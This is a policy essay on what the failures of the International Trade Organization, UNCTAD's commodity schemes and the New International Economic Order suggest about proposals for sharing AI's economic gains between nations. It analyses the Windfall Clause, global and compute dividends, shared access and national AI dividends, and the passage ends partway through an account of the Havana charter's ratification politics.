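# What Failed Postwar Trade Institutions Teach About Sharing the Gains from AI Between Nations

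## The three postwar schemes and the idea of AI benefit-sharing

AI benefit-sharing usually refers to efforts to speed or widen other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. Its supporters worry that those gains will be concentrated in the few countries that host the leading AI companies. Poorer countries had a similar worry about trade, and from the 1940s to the 1980s they pressed for international rules that would give them a larger share of the world's income. They placed most of their hopes in three projects: the International Trade Organization (1945–50), the commodity schemes of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (1976–89) and the New International Economic Order (from 1974). All three fell far short of their founders' aims. Historians and economists disagree about why, and the disagreement matters for AI because a plan that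 fails to get through a legislature needs a different remedy from one with bad economics.

### The three schemes

The International Trade Organization (ITO) began as an American and British plan for a trade institution alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which would handle money and lending. By the end of 1945 the two governments had agreed on a set of proposals. After talks in London and Geneva, 56 countries met at Havana in November 1947 and finished a charter the next March, which 53 of them signed. The charter still needed ratification, the domestic approval that makes a treaty binding on a state, and most governments waited to see what the United States would do, as Toye recounts in *The International Trade Organization*. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would not go ahead. Meanwhile 23 countries had put a narrower tariff treaty,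 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), into effect as a stopgap. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, it remained the only multilateral instrument for trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995.

The commodity schemes came from the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which first met in 1964 and where developing countries bargained together as the Group of 77. Many of these countries depended on exporting a few raw materials with unsteady prices. At Nairobi in May 1976, UNCTAD adopted a programme covering 18 commodities, among them coffee, copper, rubber and tin. It planned a series of commodity agreements, which are treaties between producing and consuming countries to keep the price of a raw material within limits. A new institution, the Common Fund, would finance them all. The Common Fund for Commodities, in its own published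 history, gives most of the credit to Gamani Corea, UNCTAD's Secretary-General from 1974 to 1984. Governments adopted the Fund's treaty, UNCTAD's *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (1980), in June 1980. It could come into force only after ratification by at least 90 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the $470 million in capital. That took until June 1989, and the Fund began work in Amsterdam in 1991.

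The New International Economic Order was a programme, not an organisation. In 1973 the oil-exporting countries raised their price steeply, which hurt poorer oil importers but also led other exporters of raw materials to ask whether they could do the same. On 1 May 1974, at a special session on raw materials and development, member states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) and an accompanying Programme of Action. They complained that developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people but 30 per cent of its income, and set out twenty principles for a new system, including fairer prices, control over natural resources, regulation of multinational companies and access to technology.

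The three schemes were connected, so they should probably count as fewer than three independent failures. According to Toye, the debates over the Havana charter influenced the thinking that led to UNCTAD. UNCTAD then became the main forum for negotiating the New International Economic Order, and governments stated in the Common Fund's preamble that they meant the fund as a contribution to such an order (*Agreement establishing the Common Fund for Commodities*, UK Treaty Series, 1992).

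### How international rules can shift income

Rules between states can move income towards poorer countries in roughly three ways: by exempting them from obligations, by supporting the prices of what they sell, or by giving them money or goods.

An exemption is permission for poorer countries to depart from a trade rule that binds others. El Salvador's delegate at Havana described the principle as "unequal treatment for unequally developed countries". In practice, countries fought mostly over import quotas, which cap the quantity of a good that may enter a country. A quota on foreign cloth raises the price of cloth at home and gives local mills room to grow. The *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) banned such quotas in general but allowed exceptions under Article 13. If a government had made no tariff promise on a product, it had to notify the ITO, explain its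 reasons and say how long it wanted the measure to last. The ITO had to answer within ninety days, barring unforeseen difficulties. If it did not, the government could go ahead. For some industries, including those that had started up between 1939 and 1948, approval would be automatic.

Exemptions move income across borders only indirectly. A country's own consumers are the first to pay for its quotas. Foreign exporters lose sales, but the country gains only if the protected industry eventually becomes worth having. The negotiators acknowledged in the same Article 13 that unwise protection would burden the economy of the country using it.

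Price support works through what a country earns from its exports. UNCTAD favoured the buffer stock, a store of a commodity that a manager buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. It can be used to raise the average price or only to steady it. Suppose a country exports 100,000 tonnes of cocoa a year and an agreement holds the price $200 a tonne above what it would otherwise be. Buyers then pay that country an extra $20 million every year, which transfers income to it. Now suppose that the manager instead raises the price by $200 in bad years and lowers it by $200 in equally many good ones. The country gets a steadier income, which is worth something, but no more of it over time. Developing countries wanted both higher and steadier prices. The 1974 principles call for a "just and equitable relationship" between the prices of their exports and their imports, with sustained improvement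 as the goal, which steadier prices alone would not achieve.

A transfer is money or goods given without an equivalent return, and foreign aid is the usual example. It is the simplest of the three and the most open to opposition, because its cost appears in the donor's budget, whereas consumers pay for price support a few pence at a time and may never notice.

| Scheme | Exemptions | Price support | Transfers |
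|---|---|---|---|
| International Trade Organization | Main channel: import quotas and new preferential tariffs for development (Articles 13 and 15) | Rules for any commodity agreements that governments chose to make (Chapter VI) | None of its own, only co-operation with other bodies on finance and skills |
| Commodity schemes | None | Main channel: the Common Fund's First Account, for buffer stocks | Small: the Second Account, for development projects |
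| New International Economic Order | Preferential treatment with nothing asked in return | Fair prices for raw materials against imports | Better conditions for the flow of finance to developing countries |

The ITO fits poorly with the other two schemes because it was mainly meant to free trade. Its American supporters wanted lower tariffs and an end to discrimination, especially the preferences that Britain and its dominions gave one another. The US delegation added the chapter on economic development later, drafting it in London in 1946 after India, China, Lebanon, Brazil and Chile had asked for the right to use quotas. The University of Warwick's *International Trade Organization*, a short summary of the episode, describes the development provisions as appearing "more as exceptions" to the rules than as part of them. That seems right, though the charter's first article does list industrial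 development among the organisation's objectives, ahead of tariff cuts. It is impossible to know how generous the exemptions would have been, since the countries that negotiated them interpreted many of the provisions very differently. The ITO was therefore at most partly redistributive, and its collapse is weak evidence about whether states will agree to redistribute.

### Three kinds of failure

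"Failure" covers rather different things here, and the word needs pinning down before anyone draws a lesson from it.

The ITO never legally came into being because the Havana charter did not meet its own conditions for entering into force, and no country ever had obligations under it. But much of what the charter's sponsors wanted survived through GATT, which went on cutting tariffs for decades. GATT also had a procedure, in Article XVIII, for approving protective measures in aid of development. The wider package disappeared, including rules on employment, investment, cartels and commodity agreements, and a forum that poorer countries might have found more attractive than GATT, which came to be known as a rich men's club.

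The Common Fund did open, but it fell short in timing, size and purpose. Its treaty entered into force thirteen years after the Nairobi resolution. UNCTAD had aimed for $6 billion, with governments contributing $2 billion and the Fund borrowing the rest. The buffer-stock account ended up with $400 million. That is a fifth of the planned $2 billion, which is a fairer comparison than the full $6 billion (a fifteenth) because the Fund could borrow against its capital too. The Fund never made full use of the account for its original purpose. It became a modest lender and grant-maker for commodity projects, and still is. The United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026), a notice of changes to the treaty, records that amendments removing buffer stocks from the Fund's functions took effect on 10 January 2026.

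The New International Economic Order failed at implementation. Its Declaration passed as a General Assembly resolution, so it needed no ratification but was not binding. Some states had qualified their support from the start, and in the General Assembly that year one delegate regretted the "many" reservations and asked for the political will to implement the two resolutions. About a decade of negotiation followed. Wealthy importing countries resisted because they were wary of limits on markets and of losing economic power. The programme has no specific end date, but it lost momentum in the 1980s as governments turned to liberalisation.

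This report judges each scheme by what its founders set out to do. It treats how poorer countries fared in these decades as a separate matter, since their fortunes also depended on much besides these three schemes.

### What AI benefit-sharing means

The 1974 Declaration states that the "benefits of technological progress are not shared equitably", a sentence that could appear in a current paper on AI. Its twenty principles include a demand for access to modern science and technology, and for help in creating technology suited to developing countries' own economies.

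*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest recent treatment of AI benefit-sharing. It defines benefit-sharing as anything done to help other countries gain AI's economic or wider social benefits, or gain them sooner. It uses the term "frontier AI states" for the countries expected to do most of the sharing, which are those that host the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier.

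They sort the options by what a country would receive:

- **Resources** for building AI: data, skilled people, information about how developers train models, and above all compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) on which AI systems are trained and run. States could pool chips in a common facility, much as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN.
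- **Access** to finished systems, through cheaper subscriptions, subsidies or models that anyone may download.
- **Financial proceeds**, meaning a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which a company commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous.

The choice between sharing cash, compute or access to AI affects who gains first. Cash can go straight to the poorest people, who can spend it on anything. Compute goes first to a country's programmers and firms, and it is of little use where skilled people or data are missing. Access to AI depends on other things, such as an internet connection, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

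Dennis and colleagues find three motives in calls for sharing the benefits of AI. One is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. They take seriously the possibility that markets will achieve this unaided, noting that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded one family of free models hundreds of millions of times. But they also calculate that a month of moderate use of a leading model through its developer's paid interface cost about $18 in early 2025, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast.

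Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. People with this motive worry less about the price of a foreign AI system than about depending on it. In their view, a cheap subscription might not help, and might even leave a country worse off if the supplier can later withdraw it.

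The remaining motive is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may share benefits to win partners, open markets, or persuade other countries to accept safety standards. China has made "shared benefits" one of three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and an American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for access and training in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues observe that the same feature can look like a fault or an advantage depending on the motive. For example, advocates of self-determination fear giving the sharing state leverage over the recipient, but a foreign ministry may be paying for that leverage.

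Matching these options to the channels of the postwar schemes is an inference, since Dennis and colleagues draw their precedents from elsewhere, such as vaccine funds and the sharing of civilian nuclear technology. Sharing proceeds is a transfer, and free compute is a transfer in kind. Lower prices for poorer users resemble price support, except that they reduce the price of what a country buys, while a commodity agreement raises the price of what it sells. The closest equivalent to an exemption would be relief from export controls on advanced chips. On this reading, the AI proposals rely most on transfers, which the ITO lacked and the Common Fund used only in a small way. For transfers alone, the closer precedent may be ordinary foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more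 than that.

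## How the proposals for sharing AI gains would work

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would draw on profits that nobody has earned yet, whereas foreign aid comes out of a yearly budget, and the parliament voting for it knows roughly what it will cost. The proposals' designers have to specify in advance who would pay, what would trigger the payments, who would receive them, and who would decide how to spend the money, which nobody has really settled.

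| Proposal | Who pays | What sets off payment | Who receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Yearly profit above a set share of world output | Charitable projects or every living person, depending on the version | Experts, trustees or a mixed board |
| Global dividend | Companies (shares or levies) or governments (taxes) | No fixed trigger; payments could start small | Individuals, the poorest first | A new global fund, still undesigned |
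| Compute dividend | Owners of data centres, or states that buy chips | No fixed trigger | Individuals, researchers or states | Whoever allots the compute |
| Shared access | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | None needed | Users in poorer countries | Developers and their home governments |
| National dividend | Companies within one state's tax system | A domestic law | That state's citizens | Its legislature |

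### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most fully developed of these proposals. An AI company would commit to sharing its windfall profits in a contract with a body that would later distribute the money. The contract would need the approval of the company's board but not of any government. The postwar schemes did need governments to agree, and the ITO's charter never took effect because too few ratified it.

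O'Keefe and colleagues count profit before income tax for the whole corporate group, including subsidiaries. They divide it by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and apply rates that rise in steps, like income tax bands.

| Slice of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
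| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

They offer these figures as an illustration and expect a real clause to look different, but they give reasons for most of them. Profit is measured against world output so that the thresholds rise as the world gets richer, and a company does not owe a fortune merely because of that growth. The 1 per cent rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant mainly as a rehearsal. The company gets used to paying, the distributing body learns to handle money while the sums are small, and the company would later find it harder to convince a court that it had never meant to be bound. The 20 per cent rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a company in that band would in effect pay a second corporate tax on its profits within the band. Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so a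 company never ends up poorer for crossing one and has no sudden reason to hide profits.

World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The zero band therefore ends at about $118 billion in yearly profit, and the 20 per cent band begins at about $1.18 trillion. Here is what three imaginary companies would owe, with each payment shared equally among roughly 8.2 billion people.

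| Profit as share of world output | Profit | Payment | Payment as share of profit | Per person in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $59 billion | nothing | 0% | nothing |
| 0.5% | $591 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.8% | 58 cents |
| 2% | $2.36 trillion | $247 billion | 10.5% | $30 |

In the last row, the company pays 1 per cent, or $10.6 billion, on the $1.06 trillion slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output. It then pays 20 per cent, or $236 billion, on the remaining $1.18 trillion.

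Even if a company far more profitable than any in history paid $247 billion a year, that would come to only about $30 for each person on Earth. Thirty dollars would buy less than two months of the paid AI use that Dennis and colleagues priced at $18 a month in early 2025, and their figures imply that it equals a little over a week of Ethiopia's GDP per head. If the $247 billion went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, each person would get about $300. To give everyone on Earth a dollar a day from its payments, one company would have to earn about 11.4 per cent of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company passing 10 per cent.

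The brackets also apply to each company separately, so four companies that each earned 0.5 per cent of world output would owe about $19 billion between them, while one company with the same total profit would owe $247 billion. The clause is in effect a charge on concentration, and if AI profits are huge but spread over a dozen firms, they would owe very little. That may be appropriate, since O'Keefe and colleagues worried mainly about concentrated wealth. But a developing country that wanted a share of AI's gains would have no reason to care how many American companies had earned them.

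### Has anyone reached the first threshold?

As of 2020, only one company, the Saudi state oil producer Aramco, had profits above 0.1 per cent of world output. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, had earned about 0.06 per cent in 2018. At least two technology companies have now passed 0.1 per cent. NVIDIA (2026), which designs most of the chips used to train AI, reported $141.5 billion of income before tax for the year to 25 January 2026, or 0.12 per cent of 2025 world output. Alphabet, Google's parent, made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to the business news site Verdict, so its profit before tax must also have been above 0.1 per cent.

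NVIDIA's profits have since grown much larger. It reported operating income of $63.7 billion and $77.5 billion in the two quarters that ended in October 2026. The six-month total of $141.2 billion already exceeds $126.3 billion, which is 0.1 per cent of the IMF's projected world output for all of 2026.

If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would have owed 1 per cent of its profits above $118.2 billion for the year to January 2026. That is about $233 million, or under three cents per person worldwide. It is also about half of the Common Fund's original capital, unadjusted for inflation.

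O'Keefe and colleagues partly had such a company in mind. Their definition of a firm covers anyone who builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI systems that could generate windfall profits. Alphabet fits easily, and NVIDIA might too, since it releases AI models of its own, though it earns its money from chips. But their argument is mostly about AI labs whose systems replace human work, and the 0.1 per cent line only marks the start of the rehearsal stage. They put the windfall itself at around 1 per cent, more than eight times NVIDIA's profit for that year. The clause also applies to total profit, whether or not it comes from AI. Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising, and Aramco was above the line in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI.

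The answer also depends on how one measures the world economy. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion. The first threshold would then be $210 billion, and both NVIDIA's profit and Alphabet's would fall short. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest leaving the estimate to a designated body such as the World Bank, but a contract would also have to name the measure.

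The clause binds only companies that sign it, and none of the leading ones appears to have done so. *The Intelligence Dividend*, a proposal by Valenti posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the clause as mostly unused. Valenti would start with a fee that does not depend on profits, a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. The sums would be small. A centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a $3 fee would raise about $2.6 million.

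### Why a company might sign, and where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost a company little and might benefit it. It could win goodwill, help to recruit researchers who care about social responsibility, and make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax the company later. To estimate the cost, they imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Those earnings would oblige it to give away $488 billion a year. Discounting these payments by 10 per cent a year back to 2019 and multiplying by the 1 per cent chance gives an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

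Their legal argument is similar. Directors of an American company have a duty to manage it carefully for shareholders, and giving away a tenth of a giant profit might look like a breach of that duty. But under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, courts tend to respect a decision that looked reasonable when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which may cost a company almost nothing when it grants them but billions later.

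The promise's cost today depends heavily on when the windfall begins. If it began ten years after signing instead of forty-one, with everything else in O'Keefe and colleagues' example unchanged, that cost would rise from $649 million to about $17 billion. They call the project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of huge profits has less reason to sign. A later section discusses whether a company that had signed would still pay.

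They are much less definite about what happens once the money leaves the company. They sketch three possible recipients:

- **A grant-making fund**, whose managers would be experts in fields such as public health and economics and would pay for the projects that did most for human welfare. Managers could not approve grants that mainly helped their own country, and a cap could limit what any one country received.
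- **A trust** with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Trustees could pay out cash or invest it, and beneficiaries could hold them to account in court.
- **An "AI for Good" fund**, which would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might share seats on its board.

Governments appear only in the last of these, as one group among several. A finance minister from a developing country would have no vote in the expert fund and no more standing in the trust than any other beneficiary. That removes one source of deadlock, but it also removes the kind of forum where developing countries have had the most weight, in which each state has one vote. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this problem and say that everyone should have some voice. They list ways to provide it, from popular elections to a role for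 intergovernmental organisations, but don't choose one. They also leave open whether the shares should go equally to states or by population, and whether poorer countries should receive more or receive their shares sooner.

The proposals take their precedents from corporate giving, national wealth funds and private philanthropy. One precedent dates from the same period as the postwar trade schemes. Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, made so much from the atomic bomb programme that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

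### A global dividend

A global dividend is a regular payment to people across the world, funded from AI profits, shares or taxes. Its best-known advocate is Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organisation that shares its name with one of the sketches above. The organisation aims to build a global safety net against joblessness caused by AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*.

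In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova describes a scenario, explicitly not a forecast, in which AI systems do a growing share of valuable work, wages fall behind output, and the owners of AI labs, chipmakers and cloud companies collect the difference. Governments that rely on income tax lose revenue just as more people need help. Poor countries do worst because they start with less tax revenue and because machines may undercut the low wages that attracted factories. Relying on national safety nets would therefore leave out people in countries that cannot pay for them.

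The remedy would be something like a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like the one that holds Norway's oil money, but held for everyone. It would own assets tied to AI and pay individuals regularly. Yelizarova argues that people have a right to these payments because AI systems rest on public data and on knowledge built up over centuries, which gives everyone a claim on what the systems earn. If AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, they might give the public an income in exchange.

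For funding, Yelizarova considers the Windfall Clause and finds it too weak, since companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and since labs may not be the only ones to gain. The alternatives have problems of their own, which Yelizarova mostly admits:

- **Equity.** The fund would hold shares in AI companies or their suppliers. Shares are harder to dodge than a pledge on profits, but the fund would have to get them early, while guessing which companies will matter.
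- **A levy on firms that automate.** Large companies that replaced much of their workforce would pay into the fund, and AI providers would make payment a condition of access to their best systems. This works only if providers act together. One that did not ask for the levy would win its rivals' customers.
- **Taxes.** Governments would tax productivity gains or capital income and send part of the money abroad. Of the three this has the firmest legal basis, and it depends most on voters.

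The payments would begin with the poorest communities, as an income floor that rises and spreads as the fund grows. The fund could hardly start by paying everyone. Paying $1,000 a year to all 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, about 7 per cent of world output in 2025. If the fund spent only a 4 per cent yearly return on its assets, it would need $205 trillion in assets. Paying $100 a year to each person in the poorest tenth would cost $82 billion a year and require about $2 trillion in assets, which is still a very large sum but a more plausible one.

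Yelizarova offers two working models. Alaska pays every resident between $1,000 and $2,000 in a typical year out of oil revenue. The payment is set up under state law, and the state can cut or pause it when the budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation in North Carolina, pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and children's shares stay in trust until adulthood. Yelizarova plainly prefers the Cherokee arrangement because members are entitled to payments that the government cannot simply suspend when money is short.

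I'm not sure either model would work globally. Alaska has fewer than a million people and the Eastern Band perhaps 16,000 members, so a modest resource yields a large payment per person. Both also have a government that controls the oil or the casino, a list of who belongs, and courts that hear members' complaints. A global fund would have to create all of these or rely on national governments to provide them.

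Yelizarova's warning about Russia seems more useful to me. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and did not know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became very rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a steadier economy. Another way to guard against the Russian outcome is to give people payment rights they cannot sell, as Alaska and the Eastern Band already do.

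Yelizarova ends the essay's case for funding by recalling that 44 nations founded the IMF and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in 1944. She argues that crisis made this possible, so a draft institution should be ready when AI brings the next crisis. The example is selective, because the ITO came out of the same crisis, also with a finished draft, and never opened.

### Shares of compute

Some people propose a compute dividend, which would distribute compute instead of money. Their proposals differ on who would get the compute and what they could do with it.

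Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known name, "universal basic compute", in a remark on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether the future might look more like this than like a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind some future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. Altman did not say how large the share would be or who would pay for the data centres.

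*The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (2023), an academic version published a year earlier, proposed giving people anywhere in the world free computing power, but only for AI research and development. The allotment would include up-to-date models, training data and tools, so that a researcher in a poor country would not have to start with only hardware. This is closer to a research grant than to an income, since a farmer would gain from it only if somebody else built something the farmer could use.

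In the remaining version, countries would pool compute by paying for a common facility, on the CERN model, and dividing the machine time. Europe does something similar with supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, where member states' shares of machine time broadly follow what they paid in. That rule is fair among countries of similar wealth, but applied worldwide it would give the poorest countries the least. A pool meant for developing countries would therefore have to separate what a country gets from what it contributes, which would make it a transfer again.

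The value of a share of compute depends partly on whether the country receiving it has power, skills and buyers. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a country receives 10,000 advanced chips that each cost $30,000 and would rent for $2 an hour. They would earn about $175 million a year if they were rented out every hour.

With cooling, the chips need about 14 megawatts of continuous power. If the grid can supply that for only 80 per cent of hours, the income falls to $140 million. If local firms and universities want the chips for only 30 per cent of those hours, it falls to $42 million. Out of that, the country must pay for electricity and engineers, whom it may have to hire from abroad. If the chips last five years, replacing them costs $60 million a year, more than they bring in. The country would have done better to sell all 10,000 on the first day for up to $300 million, if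 the donor and export controls allowed it.

If a country can freely resell its share of compute, the share is worth at least its market price, whatever the state of the local grid, and the compute dividend is in effect a cash dividend. Poor recipients might sell too cheaply, as Russians did with their privatization vouchers. If the country cannot resell its share, the share is worth only what the country can do with it, which may be very little at first.

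I see two decent reasons to share compute instead of just sending cash. A country may be unable to buy compute even with the money, because a frontier AI state controls exports or because suppliers serve their largest customers first. A government may also want local capacity that private buyers would never pay for, such as models in languages with few wealthy speakers. Both reasons are strongest for middle-income countries that already have universities and a reliable grid, and weak for the poorest countries.

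An allotment could be a right to use machines in a foreign data centre. This would avoid the power problem, but the host could cut off access, which is what advocates of technological self-determination fear. A right to a fixed number of chip-hours would lose value as chips improved, while a fixed percentage of the world's compute would not. A country that relied on reselling its chip-hours would depend on the price of a single product, the same problem that led cocoa and copper exporters to turn to UNCTAD.

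### Access, on conditions of safety

Sharing access to finished AI systems is the easiest option to start, because a developer can lower its price in poorer countries right away, without a windfall or a new fund. At the early-2025 price, a year of moderate use cost $216, so the $247 billion from the imaginary company above would cover a year of use for about 1.1 billion people. The cost to a developer would be lower than that, since it would lose only the expense of serving the extra users and any sales it would have made to them at full price.

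Access to powerful AI systems also brings access to the harm they can do. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, therefore defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and of access to them, under conditions of safety. The definition that Dennis and colleagues use has no safety condition. The Oxford framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what a country needs before it is ready to benefit. Yelizarova is one of its nineteen authors, and a global dividend would fit under the redistribution pillar.

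The proposal is a toolkit, so it does not name a single payer or trigger. Its most distinctive feature is that it treats withholding some things as part of sharing. A country would receive models, training and perhaps compute, but not certain capabilities. My own comparison, a slightly uncomfortable one, is with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which this arrangement resembles more than it does any of the three trade schemes. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

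Technology transfer can conflict sharply with non-proliferation, because the same skills and chips can be used to help run a hospital or to attack its computers. Someone has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. In practice, the states that hold them will have the most influence over that decision, and a developing country could reasonably suspect that they sometimes call a capability dangerous to avoid competition. But a frontier AI state would probably share nothing if it expected its most hazardous systems to spread freely.

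### Dividends for one nation's citizens

The dividends that American politicians and companies discuss would go mostly to Americans. Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed taxing land and requiring large companies to give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. The fund would pay every adult citizen, and Altman guessed that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, OpenAI has since suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, announced an AI dividend meant as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

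In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed an AI dividend. Vincent, who worked on a plan for data dividends in 2021, responded with a way to fund one. The government would tax an AI company on the presumption that it profits from shared human knowledge. The company could avoid the tax by showing which data its system's capabilities came from.

These plans have practical advantages over a global one. A national government can already tax the companies, identify its citizens, and pay them. The payments per person would also be far larger, which makes the plans easier to campaign on. The $247 billion would come to about $725 for each American, compared with $30 for each person on Earth.

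The national proposals also do nothing for people in other countries, which fits poorly with some of the arguments for them. If the claim to a dividend rests on tax law, or on the public services that helped an American company grow, it is reasonable for the money to stay in the United States. But Vincent's tax and Yelizarova's dividend are both justified by the knowledge in the training data, which came from people all over the world. By this reasoning, a Kenyan schoolteacher whose lesson plans were used to train a model has as good a claim as a voter in Ohio. I find it hard to see how someone could accept that premise and still limit payments to Americans, except by arguing that a global scheme is impossible and a national one is better than nothing.

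National and global dividends may also compete for the same money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them, which is one reason they looked to private contracts. Yelizarova's tax route requires governments to send some of the revenue abroad, which would be much harder for a legislature that had already promised it to its own voters as a yearly cheque. Alaska's experience suggests that residents notice when the cheque shrinks.

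## The view that domestic politics killed them: the International Trade Organization

On this view, the ITO failed because of the same concessions that got its charter through Havana. A trade charter needs the signatures of many governments, and most of them ask for an exception before they sign. It also needs approval in the country whose market the others most want to enter, and each exception gives somebody there a reason to oppose it. Negotiators who keep granting exceptions can therefore finish with a text that nearly every delegation accepts but the legislature of that country will not pass.

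Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a strict charter would win 25 of 56 delegations and 260 of the 435 votes in the US House of Representatives, where a majority is 218. Each concession to poorer countries gains six delegations and loses ten House votes. The charter passes after four concessions, with 49 delegations and 220 votes, but fails after five, with 55 delegations and 210 votes. The negotiators see the other delegations every day and the House rarely, so they will be tempted to make the fifth concession.

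The United States had no formal veto over the charter. Minkova (2025) points out in *Ratification of the ITO Charter in the U.S. Domestic Political Discourse* that after March 1949 any twenty acceptances would have brought it into force. But the United States produced about half of the world's output at the time, as Graz notes in *The Havana Charter* (2016), and a trade organisation without it had little to offer. No signatory ever deposited an acceptance with the United Nations.

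### From the 1945 proposals to Havana

Britain joined the project partly because accepting the Anglo-American proposals of December 1945 was a condition of a $3.75 billion American loan. In September 1946 the State Department sent out a complete draft charter. Clair Wilcox, who headed the department's trade policy office, saw the charter as something to sell to other countries.

Eighteen countries discussed the draft in London that autumn. The Americans agreed to the chapter on economic development and gave countries until 1951, instead of 1949, to phase out most import quotas. The Americans could reasonably think they had conceded little, because the ITO itself would judge each request for a development quota and they expected to have great influence there.

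Twenty-three countries, 11 of them poor, took part in the Geneva talks from April to August 1947. Delegates proposed 24 amendments to the ban on quotas alone. Britain, one of the two original sponsors, ran through much of its dollar reserve in August. Before the main conference opened, its government warned that it would temporarily have to use methods that might look contrary to the charter.

Most of the 56 countries at Havana considered themselves underdeveloped. About thirty of them protested that the Geneva draft served the industrial powers, and they proposed some 800 amendments. By Minkova's account, about a quarter of these contradicted the principles the Americans had come to defend. In late December Wilcox saw three ways out. The Americans could settle for a strict charter among 25 or 30 countries, agree on some chapters and postpone the rest, or set up a merely consultative body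 with a skeleton charter. Wilcox also considered adjourning the conference, but officials in Washington replied that "a weak Charter was better than none".

The Americans had reasons besides trade to want a charter. A State Department adviser warned that going home without one would be a serious diplomatic defeat, and the delegation also feared a quarrel with Latin America and a propaganda victory for the Soviet Union. It therefore offered the poorer countries a take-it-or-leave-it package of concessions, which they accepted. Knorr, writing during the talks, judged in *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition* (1948) that such concessions were necessary for wide membership, even though the Americans had a strong bargaining position.

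### The contested provisions and their American critics

The longest quarrel was over Article 13, on import quotas for development. Under the Geneva draft, a country needed the ITO's approval before it could use one. The poorer countries, led by the Latin Americans, wanted to decide for themselves. They won a list of cases in which the ITO would have to approve. The list, set out in the United Nations Conference on Trade and Employment's *Final Act and Related Documents* (1948), covered industries that had grown up during the war. It also covered factories that processed a country's own raw materials, if new foreign barriers had cut its exports of those materials or if the materials would otherwise go to waste. The last case was any measure unlikely to restrict trade more than the other practicable measures that the charter allowed.

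Automatic approval under the exemption lasted only for an initial period. A country that had already promised another member a low tariff on the product had to negotiate with the members that would be hurt, and in some cases those members could withdraw concessions of similar value. The British delegates still thought that the Americans had been "astonishingly feeble". In the United States, the concession mainly lost the charter the support of exporters. The National Foreign Trade Council, which represented companies that sold abroad, decided in March 1949 to oppose the charter because it believed the exceptions cancelled out the obligations.

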